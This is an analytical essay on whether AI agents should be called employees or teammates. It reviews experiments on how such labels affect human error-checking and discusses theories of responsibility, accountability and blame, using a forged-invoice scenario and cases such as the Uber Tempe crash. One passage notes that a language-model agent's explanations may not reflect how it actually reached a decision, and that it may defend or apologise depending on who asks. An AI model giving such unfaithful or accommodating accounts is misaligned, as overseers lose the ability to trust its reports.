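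This result deserves some weight, but less than it got in the headlines. It depends on a subgroup of about 190 managers, or some 60 for each description, if 23 per cent of the final sample had AI agents on the chart. The public registration mentions no split by organisation chart, although the full analysis plan is not public. The difference between the two groups of managers is significant at the 1 per cent level for second reviews, 5 per cent for F1 and only 10 per cent for accountability. The researchers also did not assign companies to put agents on charts. Companies that do so tend to be larger, and the managers from them were more junior. Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI produced the same pattern, and none did.

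Another difficulty is that the descriptions given to the two groups differed in more than the system's title. The finance managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool. The AI-employee group read that ALEX-3 had joined the team six months earlier, as a direct report, and appeared on the department's chart. This combines several acts of designation with six months of apparent service, and a manager might reasonably check a long-serving system less closely than a new one, whatever its title. The experiment is therefore better evidence about designation as companies practise it than about the effect of the word "employee".

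Some of the requests for second reviews may have been justified, although Wiles told HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that managers were "kicking it down the road". The researchers also measured whether each manager's decision was correct, meaning that they asked for help after missing many errors or didn't ask after catching most of them. On that measure, managers with AI agents on the organisation chart did better under the AI-employee description, relative to the other managers. They had missed more errors, and they asked for help more often when they needed it. This would recover part of the loss in a company with a second reviewer to spare, but on a team of six the reviewer would be another clerk who also has invoices to process.

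Accounts of the study often drop these qualifications. Fortune (2026) wrote that people who saw the AI-employee description found fewer errors, which is true only of the subgroup. In the team's own summary, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues list damage to professional identity and trust among the experiment's findings, but in the March draft those results are correlations from the survey. O’Donnell (2026) is about as cautious as the evidence warrants in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, warning that the marketing of digital employees may make people worse at spotting errors.

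When the agent was described as a tool, managers without AI agents on the chart caught only about 42 per cent of the errors. They were experienced and were reviewing familiar kinds of documents, though in a hurry. For any company that relies on human checks to catch an agent's mistakes, this low detection rate is a bigger problem than what to call the agent.

### Trust, acceptance and effort under the teammate label

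Other experiments measure what people think of the AI system, and their results are more favourable to the label. Flathmann, McNeese and Sengupta had 778 people work online, in real time, with a commercial language model presented either as a tool or as a teammate. The teammate label significantly raised trust, and people wrote to the system in a warmer tone. More trust helps if people had been ignoring sound advice, but hurts if they had been right to check. Higher trust also doesn't explain the managers' behaviour in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, where describing the AI as an employee did not make anyone significantly more confident about signing off.

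*What's in a Name?* (2026), published in *Human Factors*, examines why calling an AI system a "teammate" might both raise and lower people's acceptance of it. It proposes that the label leads people to credit the system with a mind, meaning both agency (planning, setting goals) and conscious experience (feelings, sensations). In one study, 505 students read about an AI system joining their team as either a "tool" or a "teammate". Students rated the "teammate" higher on both agency and experience, and those who saw more agency in the system also found it more useful. But after the researchers allowed for this, the label itself lowered acceptance. On a seven-point scale of usefulness, the label raised ratings by 0.10 through perceived agency, while its remaining effect lowered them by 0.27. Ratings of ease of interaction and willingness to work with the system showed the same pattern.

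Opposing effects can largely cancel out, and the label's plain correlation with two of the three acceptance measures was not significant. Separating the two paths also depends on statistical assumptions, because the researchers randomly assigned the label but not the students' beliefs about minds, and the students only read a scenario. Still, the finding fits with the lack of any gain in adoption among the managers. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, with 485 students, perceived agency was only marginally higher with the label "teammate" than with the milder "support" (4.68 versus 4.35 out of 7). The corresponding change of label made no difference when the newcomer was human.

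Nosratabadi (2026), in *Data for "The Teammate Trap"*, describes two experiments on effort, each with 400 people. In the first, participants screened ventures for investment with an AI system presented as either a tool or a teammate. The second used a content moderation task and also varied how accountable participants were for the result. Nosratabadi concludes that the teammate framing induces social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the task. The second experiment is more useful to a company because it tests whether accountability can undo the label's effect.

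### The effect of having an AI partner at all

Most of what people know about "AI teammates" comes from experiments in which some participants have an AI system and others don't. These experiments measure the effect of the system, and the results would be much the same if everyone had called it a tool instead of a teammate.

The best-known study is *The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, a field experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 791 professionals to work on real product problems from their own business units, either alone or in pairs, and with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Expert evaluators scored the proposals without knowing who had produced them or how.

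Compared with people who worked alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI thus did about as well as two people without it. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups produced more balanced proposals when they used it. People who used AI also reported more positive emotions.

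For a team that already exists, however, the relevant comparison is between pairs with AI and pairs without it. Pairs with AI scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on quality, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.24). The clearest gain went to people who had no human partner, so the study is weak evidence for adding an AI member to a human team. It used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so its effect sizes are a poor guide to what a current model would add. Participants were given a chat tool and an hour's training in how to prompt it, and the researchers called the tool a "teammate" because of what it turned out to do.

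In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) studied something closer to a real AI team member. On a platform they built, 2,234 people made advertisements for a think tank's annual report, each paired with either another person or an AI agent. In a shared workspace, the agent could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images. It could do everything a human partner could except submit the finished ad. In their October 2026 revision, they report that human-AI pairs produced 50 per cent more ads per worker. If only the humans count as workers, a human-AI pair made about a quarter fewer ads than two people. The human-AI pairs produced better text but worse images, and their ads were more alike. When Ju and Aral ran the ads on the social network X, with about 4.9 million impressions, ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

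The changes in how people worked are more relevant to the invoice team than the number of ads. People with an AI partner made 73 per cent fewer direct edits to the text and delegated 17 per cent more of the work. They sent more messages, but a larger share were about the task and a smaller share were social. Ju and Aral suggest that people can delegate to an agent without worrying about overloading it or owing it a favour. More delegation went with better text, but also with more uniform ads. On this evidence, people readily hand work to a capable agent even when nobody has put it on an organisation chart, though a title could add to that tendency.

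An older experiment suggests that people may not notice when their checking gets worse. In 2023 Cymek and colleagues asked 42 people to search images of circuit boards for defects, half of them alone and half alongside a robot. As The Psychologist recounts, those working alone found about four in five defects, and those working with the robot found about three in five. The two groups inspected nearly the same area of each image, spent about the same time on it, and reported that they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. An overseer on the invoice team could likewise open every sampled payment and look at it for the usual time, but notice fewer errors.

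Reduced effort is not inevitable. Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks, in *Generative AI as a Teammate*, watched seven groups of four people brainstorm with a chatbot. Some let it do the work, but most used it to extend their own ideas. With only 28 participants, the study shows that both patterns occur but gives little evidence of how common each is. The task may matter too, since people tend to enjoy inventing things more than searching for defects, and checking invoices is much closer to the second. Experiments on blame, such as *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), also compare an AI partner with a human one, so they don't isolate the effect of calling the AI a team member.

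### The case for the title and the case against it

People who favour calling an AI system a "team member" usually want the working practices that come with the label. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), a commentary by the social scientist Nelson Lim, advises leaders to onboard an AI system like a new hire, by starting it on less critical tasks, learning its strengths and weaknesses, and setting up channels for feedback. Lim also wants one person, rather than a committee, to be named on record as accountable for how each system performs. This is good advice, and Wiles and colleagues recommend almost exactly the same at the end of a paper about the risks of the label. They add minimum standards for review, and escalation routines that supplement careful checking rather than replace it.

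The two sides agree about most of the acts and disagree about the name. The best argument for the name is that companies already have working routines for people. A new employee gets a manager, limited permissions, a probation period and a review more or less automatically, while new software may get only a purchase order. Calling the agent a team member brings it under those routines. It also makes the agent visible, so people know which manager to call when it goes wrong.

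Some of the ways organisations hold employees accountable depend on the employee caring about the outcome. A bad review works on a person because they want the bonus or fear the embarrassment. One manager told Wiles and colleagues that nobody would give the AI system a low review or withhold its bonus when it made a mistake, adding that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." In that company, calling the AI system a team member had shifted blame to something that blame could not influence. Lim asserts that an AI system is more likely to become a teammate when people treat it as one, but offers no evidence. *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, on text-based collaboration, emphasises clear roles and familiarity gained through training, and reports that simple humanlike features are not enough to motivate people.

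Leaders sometimes also hope that a friendly title will get employees to use the technology. The evidence for this is poor. The AI-employee description did not raise the managers' desire to adopt AI, though about 90 per cent of them already wanted to, which left little room for an increase. The psychologist Harris-Watson, in Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?*, warns that such titles may make employees feel that the organisation is devaluing them and become less committed to it. Managers in the survey also seemed uneasy. While 57 per cent would be comfortable managing an AI employee, only 33 per cent were comfortable with one on the organisation chart.

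The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has taken the firmest official position against calling AI a team member. Its 2024 roadmap for assuring the safety of AI in aviation lists avoiding personification among its guiding principles. The FAA treats an AI system as a tool and holds the people who design, build and use it responsible. This suits aviation, where regulators certify equipment against technical requirements but license pilots, who can lose their licences. Calling an AI system in the cockpit a "teammate" would encourage people to assume that it had qualified as a pilot does, when it had only been certified as equipment. European aviation regulators do use "human-AI teaming" as the name of one level in their AI classification, so the industry has not settled on a vocabulary.

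Etzioni objects to the word "partner", as reported in Communications of the ACM, because people have to consider a human partner's feelings, whereas with an AI system only the answers matter. Ju and Aral's results give this some support. In their human-AI teams, people who kept to the task did better than those who used messages to build rapport, while in the human teams rapport was associated with higher productivity. Habits that help people work with colleagues may not help with an agent, and a title that encourages them could make a team slightly less effective even if everyone keeps checking the agent's work.

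On balance, the helpful measures don't require calling the system a team member. The invoice company can give its agent a login, a written limit on what it may pay and an owner. It can list the agent beneath that owner on the organisation chart as "invoice-matching software", with no first name and no performance review. That would keep the visibility that supporters of the title want and avoid most of the wording that Wiles and colleagues tested. It is an open question whether managers would catch more errors under this entry than under "ALEX-3, your AI employee", but a company with a few hundred reviewers could find out in a week.

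## Responsibility, accountability and liability, and whether an AI system can bear them

Suppose a fraudster sends the accounts-payable team an $8,000 invoice that names a real supplier but gives the fraudster's bank account number. The agent matches it to a genuine order and delivery, and pays. Earlier that day, a clerk working through a sample of invoices due for payment had opened this one, glanced at it and moved on. Three weeks later the real supplier asks for its money, and the finance director asks who is responsible.

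Whether an AI system can be responsible depends on which meaning of "responsible" is intended. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart listed four meanings in 1968, and later writers have revised the list. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, complain that people who argue about AI rarely specify which one they mean.

### Five questions about one wrong payment

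Being causally responsible for an outcome means having helped bring it about, as the fraudster and the agent both did. The clerk is a harder case because the clerk moved no money, but people commonly count a failure to stop something as one of its causes when stopping it was the person's job. Causal responsibility alone does not justify criticism, since even a frozen pipe can be causally responsible for a flood.

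Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a position. Checking the sample was the clerk's job. Somebody should also have had the job of phoning the supplier when its account number changed, and if nobody did, the manager who divided up the work needs to explain why.

Moral responsibility means being open to praise or blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the usual conditions: the person knew the relevant facts, could decide freely, and had alternatives to choose from. The fraudster meets them all. Whether the clerk deserves any blame depends on details, such as whether the glance was laziness or the only check possible with 200 invoices to get through before lunch. If the workload was the reason, more of the blame belongs to whoever set it.

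*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability more narrowly than everyday use does, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be one person, such as a superior, or a body such as a court or an audit office. On the invoice team, the agent's accountable owner would explain the payment to the finance director, who could ask why a new account number had triggered no check. If the director found the answer poor, they could put someone else in charge of the agent. The owner would be accountable even if they had never seen the invoice and deserved no blame for the payment.

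This definition excludes several things that people call accountability. A log of the agent's actions makes the payments transparent, but that is not accountability unless a particular person or body has to read it and ask questions. Consulting the clerks before buying the agent is participation, because an actor gives an account only after acting. Some scholars would drop consequences from the definition, but Bovens keeps them because their mere possibility separates accountability from supplying information without commitment. Consequences can include a penalty, a reward, bad publicity or a veto on the actor's decision.

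Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. Under a rule of strict liability, it can fall even on someone who took care and did nothing wrong. In this case the company probably still owes the real supplier $8,000. Whether it can recover the loss from its bank, its software vendor or the fraudster depends on statutes and contracts.

| Notion | Question | Answer for the forged invoice | Can the agent bear it? |
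|---|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Who or what helped bring it about? | The fraudster, the agent and, by not stopping it, the clerk | Yes |
| Role responsibility | Whose job was it? | The clerk's, for the sample; someone else's, for the new account number | It can hold the task, but hardly owe anyone its performance |
| Moral responsibility | Who deserves blame? | The fraudster, and perhaps the clerk or the manager who set the workload | Probably not |
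| Accountability | Who has to explain it, and to whom? | The accountable owner, to the finance director | Not under present arrangements |
| Liability | Who has to pay? | Probably the company, at least at first | Only if the law made it a party with assets of its own |

### What the agent lacks

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, sorts agents by what they can do. The simplest is a robot that wanders around a room and puts objects of a certain shape into a bucket, which counts as pursuing a goal in response to its surroundings. More advanced agents also follow rules, and some do so under an authority who can stop them. Nyholm attributes all of these abilities to self-driving cars, and the invoice agent has them too. Nyholm reserves the term "responsible agency" for agents that can also understand criticism of their actions and respond by defending or changing what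 they do. Self-driving cars don't qualify because they can't discuss their reasons.

That was a convincing place to draw the line in 2017, but it is less convincing for an agent built on a language model. If the finance director asks why it paid the forged invoice, it will write a fluent explanation, and if the director objects that a new account number should have raised suspicion, it will probably agree and propose a rule. This exchange appears to include explanation, questioning and judgement, which are most of what Bovens requires. But the explanation may not describe the process that led to the payment. An agent that tends to say what its users expect may also defend the payment to one questioner and apologise for it to another.

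The consequences are even harder to impose, because the agent has no bonus, career or reputation that it minds losing. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, imagines punishing an intelligent machine by docking its wages, or by restraining, damaging or even destroying it, but concludes that none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered as a result, in a way that people found morally compelling.

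The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* replies that human guilt is partly a mechanism for correcting errors, because criticism from others leads a guilty person to revise how they see the situation and act differently next time. A future robot could have a counterpart, "machine guilt", without feeling anything. It would need to represent that it had done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and that representation would have to change its later choices. Correction, retraining or removal would then be a kind of consequence for the robot.

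This reply is a good one if the only purpose of consequences is to prevent a repeat. An agent that stops paying into changed accounts after the fraud has improved as much as anyone could ask of a clerk. But by that standard, a shopkeeper who recalibrates a faulty scale has held the scale to account. The Gradient's imagined robots differ from the scale because moral criticism itself would change them. An ordinary invoice agent may respond to criticism within a conversation, but it may well make the same mistake next month unless people change its instructions, memory or training. If the agent is removed, the company bears the cost.

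The agent also has no settled standing before the forum that judges it. A person who answers to a forum can speak on their own behalf and contest the verdict, and is still the same person when the verdict arrives. A clerk who has moved to another department, for example, can still answer questions about last month's payments. But if the vendor replaces the agent's underlying model three weeks after a mistaken payment, the agent keeps its login and its place on the organization chart, while the model that made the mistake is no longer there. Other copies of that model may still be paying invoices at other companies.

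The obstacles to liability and to blame are different. A legislature could make it possible to hold software liable by giving it legal standing and a fund to pay claims from, even if the software cared about nothing. It is harder to say whether a machine could ever deserve blame, and neither Sparrow nor The Gradient claims that one already can.

### The responsibility-gap argument

If the agent can't be to blame, the people around it may not be to blame either. The best-known argument for this runs as follows.

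1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The people who build and use a learning machine can neither fully control nor foresee what it will do.
3. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
4. So when such a machine does harm that nobody could have controlled or foreseen, nobody deserves the blame.

Matthias starts from the ordinary division of responsibility for machines, in which a manufacturer specifies in a manual what the product will do and thereby hands control to the operator. Someone who burns their house down with a candle that works normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias argues that this division fails for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. One example is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in a high-rise building and one day leaves an executive waiting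 for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted that wait, and it could not have removed such errors in advance because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion by considering each party that might be responsible. In his example, an autonomous military aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and they couldn't predict choices it made after learning from experience. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as anyone who fires long-range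 artillery does, but the more the machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for those choices. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow infers that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

That last inference does not apply to accounts payable. A killing requires someone to answer for it in a way that an $8,000 loss does not, and companies write off small losses without blaming anyone. The rest of the argument could still apply to the forged invoice if nobody could have foreseen or prevented the payment.

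### Foresight, control and the supervising partner

People are bad at predicting a learning machine's individual actions but often good at predicting its aggregate behaviour. The company can't tell which invoices the agent will get wrong next month, but it can estimate how many. Matthias rejects this reply in a footnote because statistics about lifts can't rule out a particular error. But blame doesn't usually require that kind of certainty. A firm that knowingly sends out vans with worn brakes is to blame for a crash even if it couldn't predict which van would crash. Nyholm similarly argues that someone who chooses to use equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm, knowing it is dangerous and unpredictable, can sensibly be held responsible for the harm.

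Matthias's hardest cases also involve machines that keep learning while in use. A typical agent built on a language model does not retrain itself between updates, so the company can test it on old forgeries before letting it make payments. The agent may still encounter a forgery unlike any in the test, but a company that never tested it has a weak excuse if it says nobody could have known.

Nyholm's main reply is that people control self-driving cars and military robots, because they set the goals, watch the results and can stop or update the machine. In his example, an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is clearly the responsible party because he supervises and would step in if necessary. Nyholm sees the machine as a similar junior partner under supervision, which leaves the question of which person is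 most responsible.

To decide who is responsible, Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who understands at least roughly how it works. For the invoice agent, these questions have different answers. A clerk can put a payment on hold, the finance director set the spending limits, the owner sees the monthly totals, and the vendor's engineers understand the software best. Nyholm does not offer a way to weigh the answers, and accepts that real responsibility gaps could appear if people lost control of their machines altogether.

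This reply depends on the supervision being real. The adult in the bank watches one child, whereas the clerk checks a sample drawn from 2,000 invoices a month. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers reviewing familiar kinds of documents caught fewer than half of the errors. Sparrow also pointed out that people who keep the final decision may depend on a machine's account of the facts, like a pilot who fires at an aircraft that the computer has marked as hostile. A clerk who sees "order matched, delivery matched" beside an invoice depends on the machine in much the same way.

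People can be held responsible without the idea of a partnership, though. Anyone who puts a powerful tool to work for their own purposes has a duty to guard against the harm it is likely to cause. Fraudulent changes to bank details are a familiar risk in paying suppliers. A finance director who let the agent pay into new accounts without a phone call to confirm the details took that risk, no matter how badly the clerk supervised the agent.

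### Several gaps, some of them tolerable

Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is only about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the gap in blame the culpability gap and distinguish it from three other responsibility gaps, which have different causes and can occur even with machines that don't learn.

In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their own conduct to one another because they don't understand the system they rely on. The original example is a doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. The clerk who can only tell the supplier that "the system matched it" has the same difficulty. A public accountability gap arises when citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, for instance because a private contractor wrote the software and won't disclose how it works. This would matter if the accounts-payable team belonged to a city government.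 An active responsibility gap arises before any harm, when people don't know they have a duty to prevent it, or lack the skill or motivation to carry out that duty. An example is a clerk who assumes that spotting fraud is now the agent's job. This gap may well be the easiest for a company to narrow, with clear duties, training and enough time to check.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. Software that displays its reasons for each match would help the clerk explain a payment, but would not make anyone read them. Insurance might compensate the company without anyone finding out why the payment went through. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "solutionism" for the belief that new technical or legal tools are enough by themselves.

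Simpson and Müller defended a more relaxed position in 2016. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is culpable. On this view, people can accept the same of AI systems if the technology reduces risk overall, each person's risk is as small as possible, and failures stay within a tolerance level "as low as technologically feasible". A Cambridge University Press chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, similarly argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem.

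Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for AI systems. The objection is weaker for invoices than for weapons, because a company can count its wrong payments, put a price on them and decide in advance how many it will accept. Someone has to set that limit, though, because otherwise the company can't claim after a fraud that the loss was within what it had agreed to accept.

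### Too many responsible people

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2025), thinks that harm from AI typically leaves too many people responsible, rather than too few, as is usually claimed. Kiener means that these people are answerable, so others can properly ask them to explain and justify what they did. A person is answerable if they caused or contributed to a harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that type, even if they were not at fault.

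Kiener's central case comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every care runs over a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but would wrong the parents by walking away as if the death did not concern him or her. The driver owes them an answer about what happened, even if it is only that the driver took care and could not have prevented the accident. Kiener argues that when a person fails to achieve the purpose of a duty, a duty to do the next best thing remains. The driver can no longer protect the child, and the next best thing includes answering to the family.

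Many people meet these conditions when an AI system does harm. For the forged invoice, they might include the vendor's engineers and testers, the manager who configured the agent, its owner and the clerk. On this view, none of them is less answerable because others are answerable too. The clerk's inclusion is less certain, since the clerk failed to stop a payment and Kiener sets aside the special problems of responsibility for omissions.

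This abundance creates its own dilemma, because a supplier can't practically demand explanations from 15 people at four companies, and picking one of them would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener proposes that someone can take responsibility by declaring that they will answer, which permits others to turn to that person without injustice. This is a good argument for naming an accountable owner before the agent pays its first invoice. An owner who agreed in advance to answer for the agent is not an arbitrary choice, provided the job came with enough power over the agent to make the agreement fair.

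A defender of the gap argument can object that Matthias and Sparrow were asking whom to blame, and that Kiener answers a different question. Kiener replies that if people reliably answered for the harm they contributed to, it is unclear why anyone would also need blame, except where the answers revealed a fault. This seems too optimistic. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that people who can systematically avoid blame have less incentive to prevent harm. Having to apologize is also a weaker deterrent than losing a bonus. Still, Kiener has shown that someone can answer to the supplier even when nobody is to blame.

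### Many hands, and the organisation as the one that answers

Organisations had this difficulty long before they had AI systems. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that nobody's part is large or deliberate enough to deserve the blame. Without any AI agent, one clerk might have recorded the new account number, another matched the order, a supervisor signed a batch of 90 payments and a treasurer released the money. Each could give a fair excuse. Kiener finds an abundance of responsibility in much the same facts. Few of these people may meet the conditions for serious blame, but all of them may owe an explanation.

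An AI system adds technical opacity and outside companies to the chain. *Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) argues that the AI responsibility gap reduces to one of two older moral problems, depending on how one understands AI's agency. These are the problem of many hands and the question of whether a collective can be responsible in its own right. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) also places the problem in how people think about responsibility rather than in the technology.

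The philosopher Christian List, who developed a theory of group agency with Philip Pettit, holds that a collective can be responsible. On this theory, a well-organised group can have judgements and aims that are not simply those of its members. Suppose three managers must decide whether to pay a disputed invoice, and company policy is to pay if the goods arrived and the price was right. The first manager thinks the goods arrived but the price was wrong, the second accepts both points, and the third thinks the price was right but the goods never arrived. If the company votes on each point separately, both get a majority and it pays, although two of the three managers think it shouldn't. The judgement that it should pay therefore belongs to the company and its procedures.

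List and Pettit argue that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and weigh the relevant considerations, and has control over what it does. A company with functioning management can meet these conditions. Unlike the invoice agent, it also owns money, has a reputation to protect and officers who speak for it, and continues to exist when its staff and software change. Bovens likewise allows the actor in an accountability relationship to be an organisation.

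A company can't suffer any more than software can, so Sparrow's condition on punishment seems to exclude companies too. That suggests suffering is too strict a test for accountability, whatever its role in punishment. Accountability seems to require that the consequences reach somebody who cares about them and can change how things work. A fine reaches a company's shareholders and managers. Retraining the invoice agent affects people only through the company that uses it or the vendor that maintains it. List thinks AI systems might one day qualify as responsible agents on the same terms as companies, so the theory does not exclude them permanently.

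The company can answer to the supplier without settling who answers within the company. The supplier gets its $8,000 and doesn't need to know the clerk's name. But if the inquiry ends there, the finance director never has to explain the missing phone call, and the next forged invoice may go through the same way.

### Dividing responsibility by calculation

Some researchers try to divide responsibility numerically. In 2019, Friedenberg and Halpern proposed dividing a group's blame using the Shapley value, a game theory method for sharing out a joint result. Each member's share is the difference that member makes when added to the group, averaged over every possible order of adding the members.

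Suppose that a forged invoice will not be paid if both the agent and the clerk check the account number. The chance of payment is 30 per cent if only the agent fails to check, 10 per cent if only the clerk fails, and 80 per cent if both do. If the agent's failure is counted first, it adds 30 percentage points and the clerk's adds 50. If the clerk's is counted first, it adds 10 points and the agent's adds 70. Averaged over the two orders, the agent's failure adds 50 points and the clerk's adds 30, so the agent gets five-eighths of the responsibility and the clerk three-eighths. Colleagues may divide responsibility differently. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* reports experiments in which people held a person more responsible when the partner was an AI system than when it was another person.

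Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that with such methods, whoever contributes more to the task may end up with more of the blame. They also want to judge an AI system by what it ought to take into account, and not only by its actual effects. They begin with the decision to use the system at all, and measure how blameworthy it is by how much it raises the probability of a bad outcome:

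blameworthiness = max(0, P(wrong payment with the agent) − P(wrong payment with people only))

If the clerks alone would have got 0.6 per cent of payments wrong and the team with the agent gets one per cent wrong, the result is 0.004, or eight extra wrong payments among 2,000 invoices. Qi and colleagues then multiply this by a discount factor between zero and one to allow for the money the system saves. A factor of 0.5 reduces the result to 0.002. If the clerks alone would have got 1.5 per cent wrong, the result is zero, although the team still makes 20 wrong payments every month.

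One proposed rule assigns responsibility for a single bad outcome according to whether the AI system asked for human help. If it did, and people working without it would have made the same mistake, the human who decided is responsible. If it didn't, the AI system and whoever designed the mechanism for flagging doubtful cases are responsible. The clerk saw the forged invoice in a routine sample, not because the agent had flagged it, so under this rule the clerk bears no responsibility. If the agent had flagged the invoice and the clerk had approved it after the same short glance, the clerk would be fully responsible.

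The rule is sensible about flags, but it leaves out much that matters, including how long the clerk had for each invoice, who set that workload and what the fraudster did. The discount for savings is also questionable when one party saves the money and another bears the loss. The agent can't repay $8,000 or answer to the finance director, so the company still has to decide which person or department takes over the share the rule assigns to the AI system.

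## Whom people blame when a mixed team fails

Few companies will calculate anyone's share of responsibility for an $8,000 payment. Colleagues, managers and the unpaid supplier will decide for themselves who was at fault, often before anyone has established what happened. They frequently blame a person rather than the software, sometimes rightly.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who operate automated systems can end up protecting the technology, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the moral and legal blame despite having had limited control, and the technology still looks sound. This can happen without anyone intending it, because of how a company divides the work or how journalists report an accident.

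In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down after operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water. Newspapers blamed the accident on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators wrongly inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. The clogged pipe that started the accident had been causing problems for weeks, and the plant's managers had kept the reactor running.

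Thirty years later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the flight computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. The warning then came back whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. All 228 people aboard died. American news outlets concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

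The operators and pilots did make serious mistakes, but Elish argues that they received too much of the blame. The people who designed the displays or put off the repairs also had a good deal of control over the outcome, and the early coverage hardly mentioned them.

People don't always blame the operator. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software error led technicians to believe that the machine had delivered no dose, so they gave another. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones form most easily straight after a sudden, well-publicised accident. They are also more likely when the operator could see that something was wrong, and when the automation worked as intended,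 so that only the operator seems to have failed.

Elish chose a few famous accidents and relied largely on American press coverage, so the article explains how the pattern can arise but not how common it is. Newspapers also won't cover a forged invoice. Still, some of the same conditions exist in an accounts-payable office. The agent matched the order and the delivery as its designers intended, and the log contains the name of the clerk who opened the invoice and moved on.

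### The Uber test car

Elish also discussed the first death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving test car. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. An Arizona court did not conclude the case until 2023.

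The US National Transportation Safety Board set out the sequence in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. When it registered that a crash was imminent, it did not apply emergency braking because Uber had designed it to rely on the operator to act. Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. Vasquez had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

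The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against inattention, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's light supervision of testing. NTSB reports do not assign legal fault, but prosecutors also focused on Vasquez. They charged her with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Police said that she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program, and that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car alone. Fortune (2019) reported that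 Uber had cut back to one operator per car less than five months before the crash, while other companies used two.

The case only partly fits Elish's description, because Vasquez had real control and did not use it. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone in the operator's seat could reasonably have been expected to respond instantly. The NTSB's findings partly answer that question, since the board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

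But the NTSB also called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the loss of vigilance that sets in when people watch a machine and seldom have to intervene. Uber could have anticipated this and kept a second person in the car. Blaming Vasquez was therefore fair but incomplete. It is harder to see why only she faced criminal charges, when Uber had designed a job that people predictably do badly. Uber did settle with Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor barred it from testing in the state.

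### Four experiments on loan decisions

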